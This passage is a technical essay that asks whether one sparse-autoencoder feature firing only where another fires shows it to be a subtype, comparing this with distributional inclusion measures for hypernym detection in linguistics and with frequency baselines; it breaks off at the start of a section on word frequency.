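# Activation inclusion as evidence that one model feature is a subtype of another

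## What the inclusion test measures and what a subtype claim asserts

Activation inclusion holds between two features extracted from a neural network when feature B fires only where feature A fires. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often read this as a sign that B is a subtype of A, as "dog" is a subtype of "animal". This reading is natural because every dog is an animal. How far it holds depends on how researchers count the firings and what they mean by "subtype".

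A language model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and a vision model does the same with patches of an image. The single entries of such a vector, the neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

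x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's nonnegative activation on input x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activation, so nearly all the fᵢ(x) are zero on any one input. A feature is one entry in this dictionary. Researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing a short label for the pattern they see.

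Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and the largest has about 17 billion ordered pairs of features. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, point out that a flat list of concepts is hard to navigate, and that steering a model by turning features up or down requires finding and changing many of them at once. With a hierarchy, one could change a parent feature and let the change carry down to its children.

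Building such a hierarchy from inclusion takes little computation, because the test needs only counts of firings. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses inclusion to find nested features in two small language models without semantic labels. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) derives 114,762 parent-child pairs from the way features fire together in a single dictionary of 131,072 features. One chain of these pairs runs from food to potatoes to hash browns.

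Peng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look at firings instead of directions. Their argument applies to a child that fires only where its parent fires. For any λ ≥ 0, we can add λ times the child's activation to the parent's activation, and subtract λ times the parent's direction from the child's direction, without changing the reconstructed vector. Each feature still fires on exactly the same inputs as before, but its direction may differ, so the reconstruction can't be used to determine which pair of directions is right.

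### Counting the firings

The inclusion of B in A, which some papers call coverage, is the share of B's firings on which A also fires:

P(A|B) = (inputs on which both A and B fire) ÷ (inputs on which B fires)

The researcher chooses the threshold above which an activation counts as firing and the cutoff above which a pair counts as parent and child. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) defines the test with a firing threshold of zero and leaves the cutoff open. The table gives counts over 20,000 tokens for an invented pair, an "animal" feature A and a "dog" feature B.

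| | A fires | A silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fires | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| B silent | 904 | 18,996 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The inclusion of B in A is 96/100, or 0.96, and the inclusion of A in B is 96/1,000, or 0.096. A is the candidate parent because the first value is much higher. The pair passes at a cutoff of 0.9 and fails at 0.99.

Now suppose that A was barely above zero on ten of the 96 shared tokens. A slightly higher threshold for A moves those ten into the "A silent" column, inclusion drops to 0.86, and the pair also fails at 0.9, although nothing about dogs or animals has changed. Cao and colleagues consider this sensitivity one of the measure's two main defects. The other is that a feature that fires very often comes out as the parent of many features, whatever it stands for.

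The SAE's design also affects which features fire. Many recent SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero, so A can have a positive score and still not fire because k other features scored higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Some of the exceptions in a firing table may therefore come from this cutoff rather than from what A detects.

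A cutoff below 1 also lets a child have several parents. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a child with three parents in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each parent fires on most of the 484 positions where the child is active, and on many more where it is not. A subtype can have several parents, since a violin is both a string instrument and a wooden object. But the three parents fire together on over nine tenths of the child's positions, and their joint firing matches those positions far more closely than the firing of any one parent does. This pattern would fit a feature for the overlap of three contexts as well as it fits a subtype of three broader kinds.

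### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that B is a subtype of A may be making one of three claims. The sample claim is that B fires only where A fires in the sample at hand. The stronger, any-input claim is that B would fire only where A fires on any input. The kind claim is that the concept B stands for is a kind of the concept A stands for, so that everything falling under B's concept also falls under A's because of what B's concept is. This last relation is called subsumption, and most readers will take the dog-and-animal comparison to mean it.

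Given a threshold and a cutoff, counting settles the sample claim but not the any-input claim. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for groups of features. A group "separates" a concept when its joint firings match the concept on the available data. It "approximates" the concept when the match holds, up to a small error, over the whole space of possible activation vectors. A group can separate a concept perfectly and still fire across large regions of that space where there were no data points. Similarly, two features that nest on one body of text may not nest on another.

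The kind claim also doesn't guarantee the other two, because features are learned detectors and can miss cases. In absorption, for example, a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific feature activates on instead, so a real subtype can fail the test.

Some systems make inclusion true by construction. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each child to a parent and sets the child's activation to zero wherever the parent is inactive. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, applies the same rule to its artificial features, with dog breeds under "dog" as its example. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since its designers decide what the features are. In a trained dictionary with this rule, however, full inclusion follows from the architecture, so it is no evidence that the parent and child concepts belong together.

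### How much a clean record proves

Suppose B fires n times in the sample and A fires every time. Let p be the true rate of exceptions, and treat the firings as independent. The chance of seeing no exception is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same expression for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shorter form, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication. For 100 firings, the exact bound is 2.95% and the short form gives 3%, so a perfect record is still compatible with about three exceptions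 per hundred firings.

The n in this formula is the number of times B fired, which can be far smaller than the number of tokens sampled. Stecher and colleagues compute their feature statistics on 20,000 tokens and treat a feature as alive if it fires on at least 0.5% of them, or 100 tokens. If a feature fired on exactly 100 tokens and its parent fired on all of them, the data would still be consistent with an exception rate of up to 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 firings without an exception, which would require about 600,000 tokens for a feature that rare.

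In practice the bound is optimistic. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so a hundred firings spread over five articles about the same court case provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials. The formula also assumes a single pair chosen in advance, but researchers tend to search for nested pairs. A pair with a true exception rate of 3% has roughly a 4.8% chance of showing no exceptions over 100 firings, so a search through 10,000 such pairs would turn up nearly 500 that look perfectly nested. Finally, the bound covers only the kinds of input sampled, so finding no exceptions in news reports leaves the exception rate on computer code unknown.

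### Same extension, different meaning

More data narrows the gap between the sample claim and the any-input claim. The kind claim poses a different problem, which a standard example from philosophy illustrates. A general term's extension is the class of things it is true of. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) observes that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. If every creature with one organ also has the other, that is a fact about how animals happen to be, and nobody could learn it by reflecting on the word "kidney".

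If we had a perfect detector for each term, each detector would have an inclusion of 1 in the other, and the test would make each a subtype of the other. That result looks odd enough to prompt a second look, but inclusion in only one direction does not. For example, every animal with a backbone has a heart, but an octopus has hearts and no backbone. Detectors for "has a backbone" and "has a heart" would therefore show the pattern of child and parent, with full inclusion in one direction and partial inclusion in the other, even though having a backbone is not a way of having a heart.

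A serious reply to this draws on Quine, who raised the example while attacking the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. If no one can draw that distinction, it is hard to say what the kind claim adds to inclusion on every possible input. Zhang and colleagues take a related position for practical reasons. They define a concept as a set of examples because interpretability methods work from examples anyway. On that definition, inclusion over all inputs is subsumption, and terms with the same extension express the same concept.

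The definition is consistent and makes concepts measurable, but it leaves out most of what people want from the words "a kind of". Someone who learns that B is a kind of A expects what holds of A in general to hold of B, and expects B to remain a kind of A if circumstances change. Zhang and colleagues note that their hierarchy reflects the learned geometry of activations, "not necessarily" human semantics. To claim that B is a kind of A, we need only a difference, possibly of degree, between inclusions that would persist if the facts were different and inclusions that depend on how the world or the corpus happens to be arranged. The claim doesn't require a sharp boundary between meaning and fact.

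A language model's inputs are text, so a "dog" feature responds to passages that mention dogs rather than to dogs themselves. A passage can be about a dog without raising the subject of animals, and a sentence denying that some creature has a heart may well activate a "heart" feature. The extension of a feature, the set of inputs on which it fires, can therefore differ from the extension of the concept in its label, even when the label is a good one.

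### Other relations that produce inclusion

Several ordinary relations can produce the same pattern of counts as subsumption, including the relation of part to whole. In a collection of photographs, a feature for steering wheels may fire only on images where a feature for cars fires, even though a steering wheel is a part of a car rather than a kind of car.

Shared topic is probably harder to notice, because links based on it are easily mixed with real subtypes. Another chain from Peng and colleagues goes from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Jazz is a kind of music, but Coltrane was a saxophonist, and he falls under jazz because texts about him are nearly always about jazz. Grandien and colleagues deliberately include both kinds of link. Their hierarchies cover "tennis is a sport" and also the tennis racket, as a specific aspect of tennis. This makes sense for navigation, since a person browsing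 the tennis features would want to find the racket there. But it means that a feature can't be assumed to inherit the properties of the one above it. Tennis has rules because sports have rules, but a racket has none.

Presupposition can also produce inclusion. A divorce presupposes a marriage, so a feature for divorce may fire only where a feature for marriage does, even though a divorce is not a kind of marriage. Grammatical context can produce inclusion almost regardless of subject matter. If one feature responds to closing brackets and another to all text from an opening bracket through the matching closing bracket, the first will fire only where the second does. Any of these pairs could have exactly the same table of firing counts as "dog" and "animal".

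## Word contexts: inclusion measures tested on hypernyms and other relations

Computational linguists faced the same problem with words more than twenty years before anyone looked for nested features in a sparse autoencoder. They wanted to automatically extract pairs like dog and animal from text, where the narrower word (dog) is the hyponym and the broader word (animal) is the hypernym. Linguists can score an inclusion measure against WordNet, a large hand-built database of English that records which nouns are kinds of which others, but no comparable list exists for the features of a learned dictionary.

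### Terms that share documents

In 1999, Sanderson and Croft, in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, set out to arrange the terms in a batch of search results as a menu, with general terms at the top and specific ones below. In their scheme, a term x goes above a term y if two conditions hold:

P(x|y) ≥ 0.8 and P(y|x) < 1

P(x|y) is the share of documents containing y that also contain x. Sanderson and Croft first required this share to be 1. Many pairs narrowly failed because y appeared in a few documents without x, so they relaxed the cutoff to 0.8 after informally inspecting the results. They call the relation subsumption. It is what this report calls inclusion, with documents as the inputs and terms as the features.

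Sanderson and Croft applied the rule to the 500 top-ranked documents for each of a set of test queries. An average query gave 2,420 candidate terms, and about 200 pairs of these terms passed. In the menu for a query about polio, "Fauci", the surname of an AIDS researcher, appeared under "virus". They remark that "AIDS" might have been a better parent, but a researcher is not a kind of either.

Eight people, six graduate students and two relatives of the authors, then judged pairs from fifty of these hierarchies. For each pair, they said whether the link was interesting and, if so, what kind they saw. They also judged random pairs of terms from the same documents, in which the more frequent term was the parent. These were mixed in with the others, and the judges did not know that the pairs came from two processes.

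| | Pairs from the rule | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 67% | 51% |
| *Among the interesting pairs:* | | |
| Child is an aspect of the parent | 49% | 47% |
| Child is a type of the parent | 23% | 8% |
| Same meaning | 8% | 1% |
| Opposite meaning | 1% | 0% |
| Another relation, or don't know | 19% | 43% |

Multiplying the shares gives about 15% interesting "type of" pairs among the rule's pairs, against 4% among the random ones. Such pairs were nearly four times as common under the rule, but still a small minority. The true share of "type of" pairs could be somewhat higher, because the judges did not classify the pairs they found uninteresting. But the category was loose. The example given for it was that *Psycho* is a type of movie, although *Psycho* is a single film.

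The largest group was "aspect of", with an actor and a movie as the example. Inclusion barely changed the size of this group, which also reached 47% for random pairs. This is harmless for a menu, and Sanderson and Croft count both groups as successes, which gives 48% of all pairs for the rule and 28% for the random process. For someone who wants subtypes, it means that the typical pair passing an 80% inclusion test was something like actor and movie.

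### Words that share contexts

Inclusion can also be measured between words that never appear in the same document, by comparing the contexts in which each word occurs. For example, we can check whether "dog" and "animal" occur as the object of the same verbs. The best-known measure of this type goes back to Weeds and Weir (2003), in *A General Framework for Distributional Similarity*. Weeds, Weir and McCarthy (2004), in *Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity*, connected it to hypernyms through what they call distributional generality. They reason that "dog" can generally be used only where "animal" can, while "animal" might be used in all of those contexts and others. The broader word should therefore occur in most of the narrower word's contexts, while the narrower word should occur in a smaller share of the broader word's.

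They tested this on 20,415 hyponym-hypernym pairs from WordNet, using the verbs that take each noun as a direct object in the British National Corpus. Comparing coverage in the two directions correctly identified the hypernym in 71% of pairs, while choosing the more frequent word did so in 70%. Every pair was already known to be a hypernym pair, so the test only measured how often each method picked the broader word. A feature researcher has the harder task of finding out whether a nested pair is a subtype pair.

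Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, separated the two directions of inference that are easy to run together:

1. If word v entails word w, then all the characteristic contexts of v are expected to occur with w.
2. If all the characteristic contexts of v occur with w, then v is expected to entail w.

Later authors usually call both hypotheses together the distributional inclusion hypothesis. For features, the first hypothesis is that a subtype's activations will be included in those of its supertype, and the second is that inclusion indicates a subtype. Inferring hierarchies from firing counts depends on the second.

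Geffet and Dagan took 200 pairs of nouns that an earlier method had rated as highly similar, and treated each pair as two ordered pairs, one per direction. Human judges had already decided which of the 400 ordered pairs were entailments. For each noun, they drew its 100 most characteristic contexts from about 18 million words of Reuters news. For each pair, they then took a random sample of 20 contexts of one noun that never occurred with the other in this corpus, and searched the web for the other noun in those contexts. Over 90% of the contexts missing from the corpus turned up online.

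| | Contexts included | Contexts not included |
|---|---|---|
| Entailing pairs | 97 | 16 |
| Other pairs | 42 | 245 |

Inclusion held for 97 of the 113 entailing pairs, or 86%. Most of the 16 exceptions came from words with several senses. For example, "capital" entails "town" in one sense, but "capital flow" uses the financial sense and has no counterpart with "town". When Geffet and Dagan accounted for word senses by hand, the first hypothesis held for 111 of the 113 pairs.

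The second hypothesis fared worse. Of the 139 pairs with full inclusion, 97 (70%) entail, compared with 28% of the whole sample, so inclusion was informative. But distinguishing word senses hardly helped, as 42 of 153 included pairs still failed. In some of these failures, the contexts were typical of a whole subject area. All the contexts found for "valley", such as "eastern valley" and "industry of the valley", also suit "town" because they suit any place. Other pairs were interchangeable only in a particular text, as when "neighbour" refers back to a neighbouring government. In a third group, one word was so abstract that it fit nearly any context, such as "element", which occurred in all the tested contexts of "violence". Geffet and Dagan thought that more distinctive contexts would remove some of these errors, but allowed that some exceptions might be inherent.

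Even the 70% is a generous estimate for subtypes, because entailment here covers any case where one word can replace another and the original meaning can still be inferred. A question about a "company" can be answered by a text about a "firm", an "automaker" or a "division", but only the automaker is a kind of company.

### Three measures and a worked example

Yes-or-no inclusion wastes information, since some contexts are much more typical of a word than others. Later measures therefore give each context c of a word x a weight x[c], which may be a raw count or a score for how strongly the word and the context attract each other. Weeds precision is the weighted share of x's contexts that y also has:

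WeedsPrec(x → y) = (sum of x[c] over the contexts that x and y share) ÷ (sum of x[c] over all contexts of x)

The arrow means that y is the candidate hypernym of x. This measure gives full credit for a shared context even if y occurs in it only once. ClarkeDE is stricter. It takes its name from Daoud Clarke, and the thinking behind it appears in Clarke (2007), in *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language an Algebraic Framework*, a thesis that treats entailment as an ordering among context vectors that can hold to a greater or lesser degree. ClarkeDE credits each shared context only up to the smaller of the two weights:

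ClarkeDE(x → y) = (sum of min(x[c], y[c]) over the shared contexts) ÷ (sum of x[c] over all contexts of x)

The third measure, invCL, combines inclusion in one direction with a lack of inclusion in the other:

invCL(x → y) = √(ClarkeDE(x → y) × (1 − ClarkeDE(y → x)))

Suppose that a small corpus contains the following counts for "dog" and "animal". The numbers are invented.

| Context | dog | animal | Smaller count |
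|---|---|---|---|
| feed the … | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| walk the … | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| own a … | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| the … barks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| hunt the … | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| a species of … | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 12 |

"Animal" shares every context of "dog" except barking, so Weeds precision from dog to animal is (6 + 8 + 4)/20 = 0.90. In the other direction it is (10 + 2 + 4)/40 = 0.40. ClarkeDE from dog to animal is 12/20 = 0.60, which is lower than Weeds precision because people in this corpus walk dogs far more often than they walk "animals". From animal to dog it is 12/40 = 0.30. InvCL is √(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.65, from dog to animal and √(0.30 × 0.40), or about 0.35, from animal to dog. All three measures are higher from dog to animal, which indicates that "animal" is the broader word.

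A hypernym should have many contexts that its hyponym lacks, so invCL includes a factor for the reverse direction, which lowers the scores of synonyms. If "elevator" and "lift" had a ClarkeDE of 0.90 both ways, ClarkeDE alone would rank them above dog and animal as a hypernym pair, but their invCL would be only √(0.90 × 0.10) = 0.30. Sanderson and Croft's second condition has a similar purpose but is much weaker, since one document containing x without y is enough to satisfy it.

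If we treat every token as its own context and give every firing a weight of 1, Weeds precision becomes the inclusion measure P(A|B) for features. However, the words "dog" and "animal" share the context "feed the …" if each appears in it anywhere in the corpus, while two features overlap only if both fire on the same token. In this respect, feature inclusion is a stricter test than Weeds precision and is closer to Sanderson and Croft's use of shared documents. This difference matters when applying results about words to features.

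### Ranking hypernyms against other relations

*Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) is the broadest comparison of these measures. Its word vectors were built from a 2-billion-word crawl of British websites combined with a 2009 copy of the English Wikipedia, and they cover the nouns, verbs and adjectives that occur at least 100 times. The paper defines contexts in six ways. Four use the words within two or five positions of the target, with or without recording which side they were on. The other two use grammar. In one, a context is a word linked to the target in the parsed sentence, such as "drink" for "cats" in "cute cats drink milk". In the other, called the joint context, it is a pair of linked words, such as "drink" together with "milk".

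The measures included the three above, several measures of plain similarity, and others, such as SLQS, based on how general a word's contexts are. Shwartz and colleagues scored every pair in four existing datasets. Each dataset mixes hypernym pairs with pairs in other relations, so the task is much closer to the one that feature researchers face.

| Dataset | Hypernym pairs | Competing pairs |
|---|---|---|
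| BLESS | 1,337 | 2,943 part-whole; 3,565 siblings; 3,824 events; 2,731 attributes; 12,154 random |
| EVALution | 3,637 | 1,819 part-whole; 2,965 attributes; 1,888 synonyms; 3,156 antonyms |
| Lenci/Benotto | 1,933 | 1,311 synonyms; 1,766 antonyms |
| Weeds | 1,469 | 1,459 siblings |

Siblings are words with a common hypernym, such as "cat" and "dog". An event pair links a noun to something it does or undergoes, and an attribute pair links a noun to a property.

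Shwartz and colleagues ranked the pairs by score and reported average precision (AP), for the first 100 pairs and for the whole list. In its usual definition, AP goes down the list and notes, at each hypernym pair, what share of the pairs so far are hypernyms. It then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of the whole list scores roughly the share of hypernym pairs in the dataset. The paper gives no formula of its own, so a comparison with that share assumes the usual one. These are the results of the best setting on each dataset when hypernyms compete with all the other relations at once:

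| Dataset | Best measure | AP, first 100 | AP, whole list | Share of hypernym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | invCL | 0.54 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| EVALution | invCL | 0.661 | 0.353 | 0.27 |
| Lenci/Benotto | APSyn (similarity) | 0.617 | 0.382 | 0.39 |
| Weeds | ClarkeDE | 0.911 | 0.441 | 0.50 |

An inclusion measure came first on three of the four datasets, and its highest scores were informative. On BLESS, only one pair in twenty is a hypernym pair, so an AP of 0.54 over the first hundred is a large gain over chance. Over the whole list, the gain almost disappears. AP matches the base rate on BLESS, is modestly above it on EVALution, and is below it on Weeds. If the usual definition applies, ClarkeDE must have tended to rank siblings above hypernyms below the top of the Weeds list. This is plausible, since "cat" and "dog" are more interchangeable in a sentence than "cat" and "animal".

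The choice of settings affects how far the table can be relied on. Shwartz and colleagues chose the settings for their AP over the first hundred pairs, so a different setting could have done better on the whole list. Choosing the best of many combinations also makes the measures look better on these pairs than they would on new ones.

Nguyen, Köper and colleagues (2017), in *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality*, used the whole-list figures as the baseline for their own system, which reached 0.454 on BLESS, 0.538 on EVALution, 0.574 on Lenci/Benotto and 0.850 on Weeds. Ranking the pairs is evidently possible. But the system used a larger corpus and also trained on about 1.9 million noun pairs from WordNet, from which they had removed the pairs in the test sets. Much of its information about kinds therefore came from a taxonomy.

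### Which relations pass for hypernymy

No combination of measure, context type and weighting did best throughout. When Shwartz and colleagues compared hypernyms with one other relation at a time, the best combination depended on the other relation. Plain similarity was enough to separate hypernyms from attributes, since an adjective like "furry" occurs in different grammatical positions from a noun. Antonyms were the hardest to separate from hypernyms. For siblings, inclusion measures did best on the Weeds dataset and measures of generality did best on BLESS, probably because of how the datasets were built. The BLESS test pairs have only 129 different hypernyms, many of them very general words such as "animal" and "object", so a measure can do well by recognising general words. The Weeds dataset was designed to avoid such repetition, and its hypernyms include specific ones, such as "strangeness"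 for "quirk".

Weeds and Weir had already warned in *Co-occurrence Retrieval* that methods based on shared contexts offer no obvious way to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and hyponyms. For example, "lift" occurs in nearly all the contexts of its synonym "elevator", so Weeds precision and ClarkeDE are both high. Checking inclusion in the reverse direction removes many synonym pairs, and invCL, which makes this check, was among the better measures against synonyms. The check works less well when one synonym is much rarer than the other, because the common word has many contexts in which the rare one happens not to occur, so the pair looks like a hyponym and its hypernym.

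Parts can also pass the inclusion test, but for a different reason. People mention wheels when they write about cars, so a window of nearby words finds the same neighbours around both. Grammatical contexts separate them better, and with those contexts the inclusion measures were the most effective at distinguishing hypernyms from part-whole pairs. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that this is because a cat does most of what animals do, while a wheel doesn't do what a car does, so the nouns in a part-whole pair go with different verbs. Geffet and Dagan saw an extreme version of the same effect. When they searched the web for two words side by side without checking the grammar, almost every noun turned up with every context of every other noun, even when the two were unrelated.

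This result doesn't carry over easily to features. A linguist can select contexts that reflect function and leave out those that reflect topic, but a count of joint firings uses tokens without that filtering.

### Contexts that the hypernym misses

The first hypothesis also has a weakness, which Geffet and Dagan's web search largely hid. A general word rarely appears in the contexts typical of its hyponym, because a writer who knows that the more specific word applies will use it. Every dog is a vertebrate, yet hardly anyone writes "the vertebrate barks". Shwartz and colleagues give this example and "the mammal arrested the thieves". In the worked example, barking is the only context of "dog" that "animal" lacks.

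Meanwhile, the contexts typical of the hypernym are often open to the hyponym too, because dogs eat and live just as animals in general do. This suggested to Shwartz and colleagues a reversed inclusion hypothesis, on which the hypernym's contexts tend to lie within the hyponym's. To test it, they swapped the two words in the existing formulas:

RevWeeds(x → y) = WeedsPrec(y → x)

They did the same for ClarkeDE. For the toy counts, RevWeeds from dog to animal is 0.40, so these counts fit the original hypothesis better. On the real datasets, the reversed measures were inconsistent. They separated hypernyms perfectly from unrelated words and did well in a few other comparisons, always with grammatical contexts. The two hypotheses are opposites, yet both had some success, which suggests that much of the signal is plain overlap, which hypernym pairs have in either direction and unrelated words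 lack.

### "A dog barks" and "every dog barks"

The way a corpus describes the world can affect which of the two hypotheses holds. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (Lo, Lam and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small invented taxonomy in which all animals grow, all mammals are furry, dogs bark and bats fly.

In a corpus of true sentences with "a", a word's hypernyms share all its contexts. If a dog barks, then a mammal barks and an animal barks, so the inclusion of "dog" in "animal" is 1. This changes in a corpus of true sentences with "every". If every animal grows, then every dog grows, but not every animal barks. "Dog" now has three contexts (bark, furry, grow) and "animal" has only one (grow). The inclusion of "dog" in "animal" falls to 1/3 and the inclusion of "animal" in "dog" is 1, so an inclusion test would wrongly classify animals as a kind of dog.

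Lo and colleagues then generated larger corpora of both types. They report AUC, the probability that a random hypernym pair scores higher than a random pair of another kind, so 0.5 is chance level. On the corpora with "a", Weeds precision reached 1.000 for all six taxonomies, including one with 74,374 entries from WordNet, and invCL scored at least 0.999. On the corpora with "every", Weeds precision ranged from 0.556 to 0.900. On the four invented taxonomies shaped like trees or networks, invCL fell to between 0.236 and 0.355, so it mostly ranked other pairs above the true hypernyms. The term in invCL that lowers the scores of synonyms also lowers the scores of true hypernyms here, because "dog" appears in all the contexts of "animal". When Lo and colleagues mixed the two kinds of corpus, both measures scored at least 0.86.

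Even with "a", the perfect scores depended on leaving some true sentences out of the corpus. "A dog grows" is as true as "an animal grows", and a corpus with every true sentence of this form would give "mammal" and "animal" the same contexts wherever one simply sits above the other in a chain. Lo and colleagues therefore left out sentences that combine a broad context with a narrow noun. Real text differs from this corpus because people do write that a dog eats and rarely write that an animal barks. Lo and colleagues also left out negation, since almost anything can follow "a dog does not …".

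On real text, from 36 million parsed sentences of Wikipedia, the two measures landed between these extremes. Weeds precision scored between 0.650 and 0.897 on four datasets of noun pairs, and invCL between 0.620 and 0.905. A breakdown of one dataset by type of competing pair is more telling:

| Hypernym pairs against | Weeds precision | invCL |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.843 | 0.872 |
| The same relation reversed | 0.754 | 0.745 |
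| Part-whole pairs | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| Siblings | 0.615 | 0.568 |

Inclusion measures distinguished related words from unrelated ones fairly well, and usually showed which word in a hypernym pair was more general. They were not much better than chance at distinguishing hypernym pairs from part-whole pairs or sibling pairs.

The results from the two corpora imply that, for features too, the sampled text can affect the direction of inclusion as well as its size. Encyclopedias and textbooks contain many general statements, which often mention a broad kind without any of its subtypes, while stories and news reports are mostly about particular cases. The direction of inclusion for a pair of features could therefore in principle reverse between a textbook and a novel.

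### The switched pairs

Inclusion measures showed one clear strength when Shwartz and colleagues compared them with supervised classifiers, which take the vectors of both words as input and learn from labelled examples which pairs are hypernym pairs. The classifiers were nearly perfect on most of the comparisons, with an AP over the first hundred pairs between 0.873 and 1.000. The best untrained measures scored between 0.773 and 0.939 on the same pairs.

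Earlier work had suggested that these classifiers might not use the relation between the two words at all. A classifier could do well by learning that "animal" tends to be a hypernym, whatever word it is paired with. To test this, Shwartz and colleagues took hypernym pairs from BLESS and switched their hypernyms, so that, for example, (rifle, weapon) and (salmon, animal) became (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). They added 139 switched pairs to the test data as examples of unrelated words and reran the best method of each type.

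| Method | Original pairs | With switched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 0.995 | 0.575 |
| cosWeeds (no training) | 0.818 | 0.882 |

The classifier accepted 121 of the 139 switched pairs as hypernyms. The measure in the second row, cosWeeds, is the square root of the product of Weeds precision and cosine similarity, a standard symmetric measure of how alike two vectors are. Its AP rose slightly, but the rise probably isn't meaningful, because adding unrelated pairs to a list can't move any hypernym pair up. It may come from cutting AP off at the first hundred.

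This result supports treating inclusion as a property of the pair. Although "animal" is a general word, its contexts do not include those of "rifle", and an inclusion measure can detect this without training on other pairs. The result is weaker evidence about subtypes. Part of the success of cosWeeds is due to the cosine, which Shwartz and colleagues did not test separately on the switched pairs. The switched pairs also combine unrelated words, such as "rifle" and "animal", which are the easiest for an inclusion measure to tell apart from true hypernym pairs. If they had matched rifles with triggers, or salmon with trout, the classifier's bias towards general words would have mattered less, and cosWeeds would have been tested on the pairs for which inclusion is least reliable.

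## Word frequency: a baseline that matches the inclusion measures

Inclusion scores for words depend heavily on how often each word occurs, whatever the words mean. Scores for features also depend heavily on how often each feature activates, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### What frequency produces by itself

Suppose that features A and B fire independently, so that B's firing gives no information about A. Then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and the expected inclusion of B in A is

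P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B) ÷ P(B) = P(A)

The baseline is A's overall firing rate, which is the same for every B. If A fires on 18,400 of 20,000 tokens, its rate is 0.92, and an unrelated feature with 100 firings will share about 92 of them with A. At a cutoff of 0.9, A becomes the parent of most features in the dictionary. A can also gain false children when its rate is below the cutoff. If its rate is 0.85, an unrelated feature with 100 firings still passes about one time in ten, so 10,000 such features would give A roughly 1,000 false children.

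This doesn't explain every high score. In the invented table for "dog" and "animal", the "animal" feature fired on only 5% of tokens. If the two features were independent, we would expect five shared firings, but the table has 96. Dividing inclusion by P(A), a correction called lift, shows this difference between a rare parent and a dense one.

The direction of inclusion is tied to frequency more tightly. Both inclusion values have the same numerator, the joint firings, which cancels when we divide one value by the other:

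P(A|B) ÷ P(B|A) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

The "dog" feature fires on 100 tokens and the "animal" feature on 1,000. The inclusion of "dog" in "animal" is 0.96 and the reverse is 0.096, so their ratio is 10, the same as the ratio of the token counts. If the two features shared only five tokens, the inclusions would be 0.05 and 0.005, and the ratio would still be 10. Whenever two features overlap at all, choosing the parent by the larger inclusion therefore means choosing the more frequent feature. The lower inclusion is not a separate finding, because it follows from the higher one and the two firing rates.

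For weighted word contexts, the result is only approximate. The numerator of Weeds precision is the narrower word's weight on the shared contexts in one direction and the broader word's weight in the other, so the numerators don't cancel. In the toy corpus for "dog" and "animal", Weeds precision was 18/20 one way and 16/40 the other, a ratio of 2.25. The ratio of the total counts was 2, and the numerators contribute the extra factor of 18/16. This factor can reverse the direction if the more common word has a larger share of its weight on the shared contexts than the rarer word does.

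With raw counts, ClarkeDE behaves like binary firing, because the smaller of two counts is the same in both directions. Its values in the toy corpus were 0.60 and 0.30, and their ratio is exactly 2. InvCL inherits this property. If a is ClarkeDE from x to y and b is ClarkeDE from y to x, then invCL is higher from x to y when

a × (1 − b) > b × (1 − a)

which simplifies to a > b. The factor that lowers the scores of synonyms can change how one pair ranks against another, but it never changes the direction within a pair. On raw counts, invCL therefore always favours the word with the larger total count, which is nearly always the more frequent word.

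### Predicting the hypernym in known pairs

*More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) tested how often the more frequent word is the hypernym, on a much larger scale than the 2004 study in which coverage scored 71% and frequency 70%. In both studies the task was to pick the hypernym from a pair known to contain one, so guessing scores 50%.

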